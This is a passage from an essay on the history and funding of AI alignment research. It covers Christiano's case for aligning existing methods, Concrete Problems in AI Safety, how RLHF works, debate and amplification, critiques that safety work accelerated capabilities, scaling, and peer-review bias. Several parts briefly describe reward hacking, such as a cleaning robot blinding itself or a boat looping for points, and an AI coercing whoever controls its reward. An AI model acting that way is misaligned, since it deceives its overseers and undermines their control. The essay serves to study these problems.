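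A small calculation shows how much depends on the first step. Suppose a year of research on aligning existing methods is worth 100 units if AGI comes from those methods. If AGI comes from something else, the research is worth nothing, or 20 units if some lessons carry over. A year of general theory is worth 30 units either way.

| Chance that AGI comes from existing methods | Value if no lessons carry over | Value if a fifth carries over |
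|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 28 |
| 30% | 30 | 44 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 |
| 90% | 90 | 92 |

If existing methods have a 10% chance of producing AGI, theory is the better choice, though only narrowly if some lessons carry over. Christiano's point about timing changes this. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years. Existing methods have a 40% chance of producing it if it arrives by then and a 5% chance if it arrives later, so their overall chance is 12%. But if work counts ten times as much when AGI comes early, the early case gets most of the weight, and the figure to look up in the table rises to 30%. So somebody who thought existing methods probably wouldn't produce AGI could still sensibly spend a career on aligning them.

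Some researchers objected that nobody could do useful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. Christiano replied that if AGI might come from existing methods, people already had a fair idea of what it would look like. He added that if they could make no progress now, they would be in serious trouble when it arrived.

MIRI's researchers had a more basic objection. They thought that aligning such a system was probably impossible, and that people would first have to understand intelligence much more deeply. If they were right, the 100 units in the table would be zero. Christiano answered that showing a problem has no solution means ruling out every possible one, and that nobody had an argument nearly rigorous enough to do that. He also argued that if MIRI was right, strong evidence for its view would be extremely valuable, because AI researchers would probably not change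 course without it. This is a good reason to try, but it doesn't make success likely. It also depends on failure being informative, and an optimist could keep trying even after ten years of failed attempts.

### Making safety publishable

Five months earlier, Christiano had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) for a wider audience of machine learning researchers. Most of the team worked at Google Brain, OpenAI or Stanford. The paper sorts five problems by what went wrong in the design. Side effects and reward hacking come from giving a system the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is difficult when the objective is right but takes too much time or money to check often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift cause harm when the objective is right but the system has learned too little, or from the wrong examples. For each problem, the paper gives examples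 with a cleaning robot and proposes experiments.

| Problem | What the robot might do | A proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | A simulated room with many vases that the robot's objective does not mention |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | A simulated world where a program can distort its own senses |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone with the sweet wrappers | A task in which the program sees its reward only 10% of the time |
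| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | A set of simulated dangers that a careful learner could predict |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office | A speech recogniser that can tell when noise makes it unreliable |

The vase example shows why side effects called for research and not just more careful programming. A designer could penalise the robot for every change to the room, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything. The designer could do better by penalising only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still isn't harmless for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.

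Amodei and colleagues worded their paper to keep superintelligence out of the argument. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so could lead to vague speculation. They listed MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and called its work more philosophical than theirs. The paper still describes frightening possibilities, such as a machine coercing or harming a person who controls its reward, or a capable machine noticing a trap meant to catch it cheating. It mentions the off switch, which MIRI had spent years on, in parentheses. A reviewer who disliked talk of superintelligence could read all this as questions about reward functions.

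Other researchers quickly took up the problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned four of the five into small test environments. In the environments that tested for a misspecified reward, ordinary learning programs collected the visible reward but failed to do what the designers intended. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called *Concrete Problems* a landmark. It is hard to say how much of this success came from the wording, because Amodei and colleagues worked at respected laboratories and AlphaGo had just made reinforcement learning famous. Safe exploration already had a large literature, so the wording probably helped most with side effects and reward hacking, on which they found much less earlier work.

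### How RLHF works

A program that rarely sees its reward can learn to predict it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this idea to train a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Christiano and others first tried it in 2017 on Atari games and simple simulated robots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, which had learned to continue text and often ignored what users asked for. They called the result InstructGPT and trained it in four steps:

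1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to thousands of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The model then gave several answers to the same request, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to give each answer a score.
4. The first network answered new requests, the reward model scored its answers, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

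The reward model turns a difference in scores into a prediction about people:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

If a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. If a rater chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's, so nobody has to write down what makes an answer good.

Because the reward model only imitates the raters, the first network may find answers that the model scores higher than the raters would. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score when the network drifted from its behaviour after the first step. The penalty is a constant multiplied by the natural logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become. If the constant is 0.5, a gushing answer that scores 3 but has become 20 times as likely loses 1.5 points, which leaves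 1.5. A plain answer that scores 2 and has become only twice as likely loses 0.35 points, which leaves it with the higher final score of 1.65.

In the best-known result, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Raters who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. Training the largest InstructGPT model this way took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

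The small InstructGPT model had learned to do what people asked, but that didn't mean it knew more. On a test of truthfulness, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models improved. Because it followed instructions more closely, InstructGPT also produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest version suggested several reasons instead of rejecting the premise.

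These models are long obsolete, but the paper shows how its researchers thought the field was changing. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that alignment research had been "rather abstract" and that they could now test a method on a product with real customers. They admitted that this approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They also argued on commercial grounds that, for their customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

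### Overseeing work that people cannot check

RLHF depends on raters who can recognise a good answer. Christiano never expected the simple version to be enough, because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of what a very capable system proposes. By about 2018 he and others had suggested three ways to give the raters help:

- In iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers. A new model learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses it on harder questions.
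- In debate, which Geoffrey Irving proposed, two models argue for different answers and a person judges, in the hope that a lie is easier to spot when an opponent points it out.
- In recursive reward modelling, Jan Leike's proposal, models that people have already trained with feedback help them evaluate the next one.

Suppose someone has to check a summary of a novel without reading the novel. With amplification, models could summarise each chapter and then summarise the summaries, and the person could check any single step in a few minutes. But every chapter summary might be accurate and still leave out a small clue that explains the ending. Yudkowsky similarly argued that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in how the pieces interact. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, agrees with him in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the period. Ngo thinks only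 debate has produced substantial theoretical results.

### Did alignment research become capability research?

Ngo accepts that Christiano was right about methods, since AI has come much closer to AGI without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But Ngo argues that researchers who joined AI companies in the name of alignment did much to make AI more powerful, until "alignment research" no longer had a definite meaning.

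He tells a similar story about three companies. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed for larger language models, partly because he wanted one that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values, and the alignment researchers then used RLHF to make such models follow instructions. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant so that its researchers would have something to align. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a web-browsing model. Some people at OpenAI had justified WebGPT as alignment research, arguing that a model that can look things up should be more honest. A commenter who worked there remembers telling them that this was a poor justification.

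If Ngo is right, estimates of what alignment research is worth should also subtract the preparation time lost when that research speeds up AI. A project worth 44 units, for example, leaves the world worse off if the lost time was worth 50.

Researchers often defended speeding up AI with the idea of an "overhang". If computers pile up while software lags behind, a later breakthrough could use them all at once, making progress dangerously sudden. Ngo complains that people used this argument to justify speeding up whatever they already wanted to. A commenter on his history defended it, arguing that earlier AI has fewer computers to run on, so it improves more slowly at each level of ability and people get more time with systems that are almost dangerous. The commenter conceded that the argument weakens if impressive AI also attracts more investment in hardware. ChatGPT seems to have attracted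 such investment.

Ngo's account of people's motives relies partly on memory and inference. He accused Amodei of having been unwilling to hold back the paper on scaling laws, but withdrew the accusation after a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had kept it unpublished for about six months. The sequence of projects at the three companies is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking. Ngo argues that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intended should not have great power, but he doesn't claim to know that faster progress has harmed the world.

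Ngo also thinks Christiano's framework ruled out a promising kind of theory. In his reading, it offered a choice between aligning existing methods and understanding intelligence well enough to build a different AI. It left out the possibility of using a deep understanding of intelligence to align a neural network that a company had built without that understanding. Ngo now hopes to use agent foundations in this way. The phrase "prosaic AI alignment" added to the confusion, since it can mean either aligning prosaic AI or a prosaic way of aligning AI.

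Christiano's 2016 post doesn't fully support that reading. He wrote that researchers would need good ideas before they knew which experiments to run, and he later left OpenAI to do theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center. MIRI's machine learning agenda had also applied theory to learning systems, so theoretical work was open to anyone who wanted to do it. Ngo is more convincing when he describes how few people at the companies did it.

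### Christiano's defence and other replies

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) still endorsed his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He agreed that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment. But he thought RLHF had contributed little to ChatGPT's success, because a model that simply imitated good conversations would have had nearly the same effect. A critic who replied to the post guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, and that most of this effect came from RLHF.

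Ngo cites the small InstructGPT model's success to argue against Christiano, but he wrongly describes the larger model it was compared with as trained on human demonstrations. That model was plain GPT-3, so the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation. In a better comparison, Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only by imitation. RLHF therefore added a good deal, as Ngo believed, but raters' preferences can't show how many people would have used ChatGPT without RLHF.

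Another comment on Christiano's post expresses doubt that the field would have gone without RLHF for long, since John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but it weakens the case for Christiano's research as well as the case against it, because RLHF's safety benefits would also have come without him. A commenter on Ngo's history called it "accounting fraud" to credit safety researchers with the good effects of their work while treating the bad ones as inevitable.

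Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote one of the most detailed replies to Ngo. Marks agrees that alignment work has made AI easier to sell but thinks this was unavoidable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. Marks also argues that skipping RLHF would have been bad science. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had worked, they could not have told whether the arguments had helped or whether human ratings alone would have been enough. Marks adds that things could be much worse, since current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. Ngo replied that most of what has gone better than expected was luck. Marks has an obvious interest in defending this work, but the argument for testing the simple method first doesn't depend on who makes it.

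Even Yudkowsky had once praised an early RLHF paper on summarising text, because it measured how RLHF breaks down when a model is optimised too hard for the reward model's score. When commenters brought this up, Ngo said it moved him somewhat towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

### Which problems gained researchers, and why?

Researchers moved towards problems they could study in the models they had. Within five years, training from human feedback went from Atari games to a commercial language model. Interpretability also grew, and Silva and Oduro counted far more safety papers about it than about agent foundations. Ngo describes the growth of "product safety", which began at OpenAI partly as an effort to stop people from using GPT-2 to write pornography.

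Agent foundations never had many researchers, so it probably lost more potential recruits than existing researchers. Methods for overseeing work that nobody can check kept their supporters, but Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to study them in a more principled way, and neither made much progress.

The best explanation for why alignment researchers turned to neural networks is that the evidence changed. AlphaGo and later GPT-3 made it look much more likely that existing methods would lead to AGI, and even MIRI had written an agenda for machine learning by May 2016. Prestige explains this step less well. Deep learning was prestigious by then, but worrying about AGI was not, so an ambitious young researcher had safer choices. Ngo recalls that DeepMind's AGI safety team struggled to recruit and mainly hired people without conventional machine learning backgrounds. A commenter who joined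 DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 remembers that the company steered researchers towards dismissing questions about existential risk as science fiction. Prestige became a stronger attraction as the companies succeeded, and Ngo admits that it was a large part of why he joined OpenAI in 2021.

Employers' interests explain better than prestige which problems in neural networks got the most work. Christiano expected RLHF to fail on tasks that people cannot evaluate, and its success with InstructGPT did not test that expectation. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic still developed RLHF, which gave them models that customers preferred at little extra cost. RLHF also got more work than its follow-up methods partly for a technical reason. The commenter who expected Schulman to develop RLHF anyway also wrote that most of those methods had not worked well on GPT-3. This counts against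 Christiano's claim that researchers could make nearly as much progress before powerful systems existed, and the same problem would have held back a university laboratory.

Marks told Ngo that some of the team's recent work at Anthropic remains unpublished partly because it makes the company's models more valuable. To publish it, Marks would have to argue with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race. A university laboratory would have had less reason to withhold its results.

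## Has scaling become the prestigious method?

The companies that turned alignment research towards their own products had all grown through scaling, which much of the field had once considered crude. The best-known defence of scaling is an essay that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published on 13 March 2019.

### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods that exploit computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". The available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add expert knowledge. This works for a while, and researchers enjoy it. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and the added knowledge complicates the program and makes it harder to use the extra power. Eventually a simpler program that relies on search or learning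 overtakes it. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only the means of discovering knowledge, rather than what people have already discovered.

Sutton took his examples from chess, Go, speech and vision. Go supports him best, because AlphaZero learned to play it from the rules alone. Chess is less clear, because Deep Blue judged positions using about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge, as Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested outsider, points out. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's designers considered this critical in the second game of the 1997 match. AlphaZero later did without such features, as Sutton would expect, but Nielsen guesses that its method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. Sutton's "ultimately" could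 mean five years or a hundred, so it doesn't much help someone choosing a project now.

Sutton incorrectly writes that statistical methods using hidden Markov models won DARPA's speech recognition competition in the 1970s. The most successful system, Harpy, relied on a hand-written grammar instead of a hidden Markov model. Sutton's description fits a later contest much better. Koch and Peterson (2024) report in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that a hidden Markov model from BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon in 1987 and won decisively the following year.

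The roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked the vision example within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He pointed out that the best image networks relied on convolution, which people had designed so that a network could recognise an object anywhere in a picture. In a picture of 28 by 28 points, for example, a patch of 5 by 5 can take 576 positions. A convolutional network looking for edges uses the same 25 weights at every position, while a network that learned a separate detector for each would need 14,400 weights and far more examples.

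Brooks also described a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would know that stop signs are red, but the network had not learned how a colour looks under different lighting. Collecting and labelling enough pictures to teach it this would also take human work. In his view, machine learning still needed human ingenuity, but people now applied it to network designs, training procedures and labels.

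He was right about that, and Sutton's essay itself mentions that modern networks keep convolution. A weaker version of the lesson still holds. Convolution helps a network use more pictures and computation, so it remained useful as both grew. Deep Blue's rule about rooks helped with one kind of chess position and could not improve with more data.

### Did shared tests create a monoculture?

Koch and Peterson tried to explain how deep learning came to dominate the field. They interviewed 45 people, including researchers, government programme managers and executives, and read archives at Stanford. They also searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords associated with five approaches to AI.

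In their account, the shared tests that DARPA had introduced for speech spread to other areas and made accuracy the main measure of progress. Other values still counted in the 1990s and 2000s. Many papers graphed accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could earn credit for learning from little data. Several statistical methods reached similar accuracy, and each was fashionable for some years. Neural networks had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s because they were slow and hard to train.

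Neural networks returned to favour in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one called AlexNet in the annual competition based on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures that people had labelled by hand. The three trained AlexNet on two graphics chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom. Its design closely resembled that of LeNet, a Bell Labs network of 1989, but LeNet had about 10,000 parameters and AlexNet had 60 million. AlexNet's error rate was more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's, a reduction of about 40%.

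Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while the number on other approaches stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop. If a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current record-holder, and making a network bigger reliably worked. Companies had the most data and chips, so they came to set the agenda. A scientist at Apple told the interviewers that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance", whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough.

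The study documents this concentration well, but its evidence that shared tests caused it is weaker. Several methods had already coexisted under such tests for about 25 years. Koch and Peterson also acknowledge that the other methods could not exploit graphics chips and large datasets nearly as well, which explains much of the change without incentives. The ImageNet contest also gave an unfashionable method a result that was hard to dismiss, an advantage that Harpy's builders lacked in 1976.

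A method can lose on a shared test because the test does not measure its main advantage. Suppose a neural network classifies 95% of medical scans correctly, and a program that doctors can check line by line classifies 92% correctly. A table of accuracies will show only that the program scored lower. At a 2017 conference, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht complained that deep learning had become "alchemy" because people understood so little about why it worked. Yann LeCun, who had designed LeNet, answered that preferring methods with a good theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light. By then, researchers who wanted theory had to justify wanting it.

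### Belief and money

In *AI's Scale* (2026), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how important scale has become inside AI companies. He quotes Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, recalling a "religious" level of belief that deep learning would keep improving with size. OpenAI began in 2015, and its researchers did not publish their scaling laws until 2020, so the belief came well before the systematic evidence. The researchers did test the belief, and the results supported it.

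Altman wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it. If so, raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion brings only as much improvement as raising it from $1 million to $10 million. MacKenzie suggests that companies may keep paying anyway because they expect the best model to capture most of the market, or because they hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to AGI.

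MacKenzie cites an estimate that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. Sutton's explanation, cheaper computing, accounts for only part of this growth. At fourfold a year, computation grows about 16,000-fold in seven years. Even if the price of computing halved every year, as Moravec assumed, it would fall only 128-fold in that time, and budgets would have to grow 128-fold to make up the difference. In 2019, Brooks correctly warned that only very large companies could afford this approach. He also thought it was unsustainable, but it has lasted so far.

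Some investors are paying for other approaches. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes several companies whose founders doubt that larger language models will be enough. Some are building world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings change and what an action will do. Others want systems to learn by trial and error without human examples, and still others combine a language model with symbolic reasoning.

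| Company | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | World models | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
| Unreasonable Labs | Language models with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

These are large sums for companies with few or no products, but Morgan Stanley expects the world to spend $2.9 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2028. Most of the companies in the table still rely on neural networks. Odyssey's chief executive compares today's world models to GPT-2, and they will need much more data to make a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The company that went back to symbolic methods raised less than a seventieth as much as Ineffable Intelligence. Prejudice is only one possible reason for the gap. Unreasonable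 Labs demonstrated its system with a design for a strong, light, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing, but Transformer's journalists got a similar design from an ordinary language model.

Scaling dominates AI funding more than it dominates researchers' esteem. LeCun left Meta saying that larger language models alone would not reach human-level AI, and he now leads the work behind AMI Labs. Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, says the field has returned to an "age of research". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

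### Is "brute force" still a put-down?

Mathematics is a hard test for the old insult, because mathematicians care how a proof works as well as whether it is correct. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps their most famous open problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

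The proof's length made it easy to mock. Alpöge himself had said that writing it out for people would produce 250,000 pages of "slop". Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted the figure was a joke and that he had made the Lean version long partly for fun. A version written for people would be nearer 60,000 pages.

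The line count was a poor measure of the argument's size. Only 6.6% of the code belonged to the final argument, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The rest built tools for it, including much established mathematics that Lean's library lacked. Volunteers found that deleting unused code would not shorten the proof much. Anthropic researchers then rewrote it with Claude, and on 25 November they released a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original.

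The mathematician Paul-Olivier Dehaye had been working on a shorter proof of his own. He was shocked that the AI had used so many of the same ideas. That overlap is hard to reconcile with blind calculation. But he wrote that the new version was still "not the proof I would find elegant" (Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*).

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight that they can share. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent user of Lean, made a similar point when he said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). McCarthy made the same complaint about chess programs. It is fair for anyone who wants understanding, but it does not make the theorem less certain. The lack of understanding may not be permanent, though explaining a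 proof takes longer than checking it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page draft guide that still rests on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove.

A result from July 2026 fits the label "brute force" even less well. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, no two inputs give the same output. Alpöge used Anthropic's model Fable to find a map in three dimensions that satisfies the condition but sends three different points to the same place. Anyone can check this by hand in a few minutes.

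In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao judged the counterexample "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The map's polynomials have degree at most seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, and every coefficient of that determinant except the constant has to vanish. Tao puts the number of conditions at 1,299, though his formula gives 1,329. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a solution would seem very unlikely to exist.

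Mathematicians later explained most of this surprising result. A cubic polynomial that is the product of three linear factors can be written in three ways as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one, depending on which factor stands alone, so multiplication sends three different pairs to the same cubic. A small change to one pair cannot turn it into another, which is why the map passes the determinant test. Tao still lacked a fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step.

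"Brute force" is now the wrong term for how these models solve problems, even if training them took an enormous amount of computation. Critics now use the word "slop" instead, to complain that the results are hard for people to read.

### What safety researchers may now neglect

If jobs and money favour large language models, researchers may neglect the dangers of systems that learn in other ways. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, thinks language models are easier to align because they absorb roughly normal human values from human writing. A system that learns only from its own experience has no human writing to absorb them from. In an early OpenAI experiment, a program rewarded for points in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Ineffable Intelligence wants to build far more capable systems that learn without human data. RLHF, as companies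 use it, starts with a model that already imitates people, so it may not work as well on these systems.

Alignment researchers studied such learners in 2016 and 2017, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *AI Safety Gridworlds* appeared, and some of that work may become useful again. Safety methods that require a different design are harder to adopt, because a company would have to give up some performance or start again to use them. One such design is a program whose reasoning people can check before they run it, and both Parnas and MIRI wanted something like it.

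Christiano's argument for studying existing methods is still a good reason to concentrate on language models, since they are the systems companies are building. Work on an unbuilt system may rest on wrong guesses about its design, and delaying it could do little harm if other approaches take decades to mature.

This argument justifies putting most researchers on language models, but perhaps not nearly all of them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that language models account for 90% of the danger and have 1,000 safety researchers, while other designs account for 10% and have ten. If the value of an extra researcher is proportional to the danger divided by the number of people already working on it, the next researcher does about 11 times as much good on the other designs. That advantage disappears if researchers are 11 times less productive without a real system to study. The real disagreement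 is about how much less productive they are.

Language models might also design their own successors. Marblestone doubts this will happen soon, because he expects them to struggle to think outside the current approach. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. If the others are right, aligning language models comes first, since those models will choose the next design. But people would then have very little time to learn how that design fails.

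## Can reputation change which research gets funded?

How many researchers study a danger depends largely on who will fund them. The histories of chess, speech recognition and neural networks can't show how much reputation affects funding, because a method's reputation and its results often changed at the same time. Experiments on peer review come closer to showing this, since they can keep the work the same and change only what reviewers know about it.

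### The same work under different names

WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining, experimented on its own reviewers for its 2017 meeting. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes how the organisers randomly split 242 reviewers into two equal groups, only one of which could see the authors' names and employers. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though a few reviews never arrived. Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then checked whether the reviewers who saw names were more favourable to some papers than those scores predicted.

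Having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable review by 1.63, having an author from a top university by 1.58, and having one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. The odds are the chance of a favourable review divided by the chance of an unfavourable one. A paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a favourable review has a 41% chance with a famous author and 47% with an author from one of the four companies. Average scores were about the same in both groups, so the gains for well-known authors seem to have been matched by losses for everyone else.

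Some of this difference may reflect real quality. Two blind reviewers of the same paper often disagreed (their scores had a correlation of only 0.38), so two blind scores measure a paper's quality only roughly. If the companies' papers were better, reviewers who saw the companies' names had evidence of quality that the blind scores didn't capture. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names bid slightly more often for papers from top universities and companies. The experiment ended before the final decisions, so it can't show how many papers were accepted because reviewers saw who wrote them.

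*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) kept quality constant by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, wrote it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute who had 42 citations. A finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent reports. In the cleanest comparison, 313 reviewers accepted an invitation that named neither author, then received a manuscript naming Smith, Inoua or neither.

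| Author shown | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Reviewers gave even the figures and tables higher marks when they saw Smith's name. They might reasonably trust a laureate on points that are hard to check, but they could judge the figures and tables for themselves.

The effect is very large, but it comes from one finance paper and an extreme difference in fame. The penalty for being unknown was also less certain than the reward for being famous. Reviewers who agreed to review after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were milder, and their verdicts did not differ significantly from those on the anonymous version. Smaller differences in status may matter much less. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*,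 asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, varied the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence of bias.

None of these experiments compared methods, but they suggest that reputation could affect the choice of methods indirectly. If reviewers favour authors from large companies, they will also favour whatever methods those companies use, even if they have no opinion about the methods. The largest machine learning conferences now hide authors' names from reviewers, which should limit this effect for papers. Hiding names is harder for grants, because a funder usually wants to know who will do the work.

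### Novel proposals

A study of grant proposals comes closer to measuring the effect of an idea's standing, because its evaluators did not know whose proposals they were reading. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with an American medical school that was offering grants for research on a hormonal disease. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, giving 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had not appeared in earlier medical papers.

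A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth scored lower. In the main estimate, a proposal in which every pair was new would score about 2.7 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than one with no new pairs. This estimate depends heavily on statistical adjustments for the topic, the author's publication record and features such as the number of figures. Without them, the difference was 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random, and they accept that very novel proposals may really have been worse.

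Their other main finding is more secure, because they did assign evaluators at random. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and the closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant did. This counts against the suspicion that experts favour research like their own. Boudreau and colleagues think experts see more of a proposal's faults.

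Evidence from journals doesn't show a general dislike of novelty either. *Is novel research worth doing?*, an analysis of peer review at 49 journals, found little relation between a paper's novelty and its reviewers' recommendations. At the journals of IOP, a physics publisher, the most novel fifth of papers were 5.8% more likely than the least novel fifth to get a positive review. A method's novelty is also different from its standing. Symbolic AI is an old approach that few investors now want, while world models are fairly new and have attracted billions of dollars.

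### When a leading scientist dies

Reputation may also affect which research people propose. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compared 3,076 small fields that had lost one of these scientists with about 31,000 similar fields whose leading scientist had not died.

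Relative to the comparison fields, a scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers after the scientist's death, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Awards from the US National Institutes of Health that led to papers in the field also fell by about 23% for collaborators and rose by about 12% for others. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

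Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that star scientists had kept rivals out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leader. If so, a funder could judge every application fairly and still support too little rival work, because outsiders had not applied to do it. Control over grants and journals did seem to matter after a star died, when fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

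A scientist's death removes their ideas and laboratory as well as their reputation, so the study doesn't show that reputation caused the whole change. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences that are organised differently. Alignment may well be organised differently, since it is a young field in which a few companies employ many of the researchers.

Even a small prejudice against a method could matter if it recurred throughout a career. *The present and future of peer review* lists methods among what reviewers may unfairly favour, and points out that small biases can accumulate. If people who use a disfavoured method were 10% less likely than their rivals to get through each of five steps, such as winning a doctoral place, a grant or a permanent job, they would be only 59% as likely to get through all five.

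A direct test would be to send reviewers the same proposal with only the method changed. This is much harder than changing a name, because the method largely determines whether a proposal will work.

### Who pays for alignment research

Most of the outside money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security, and the training and recruitment of researchers, and it expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed about as much as in all of 2025. The other figures below come from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers, and many are estimates.

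| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
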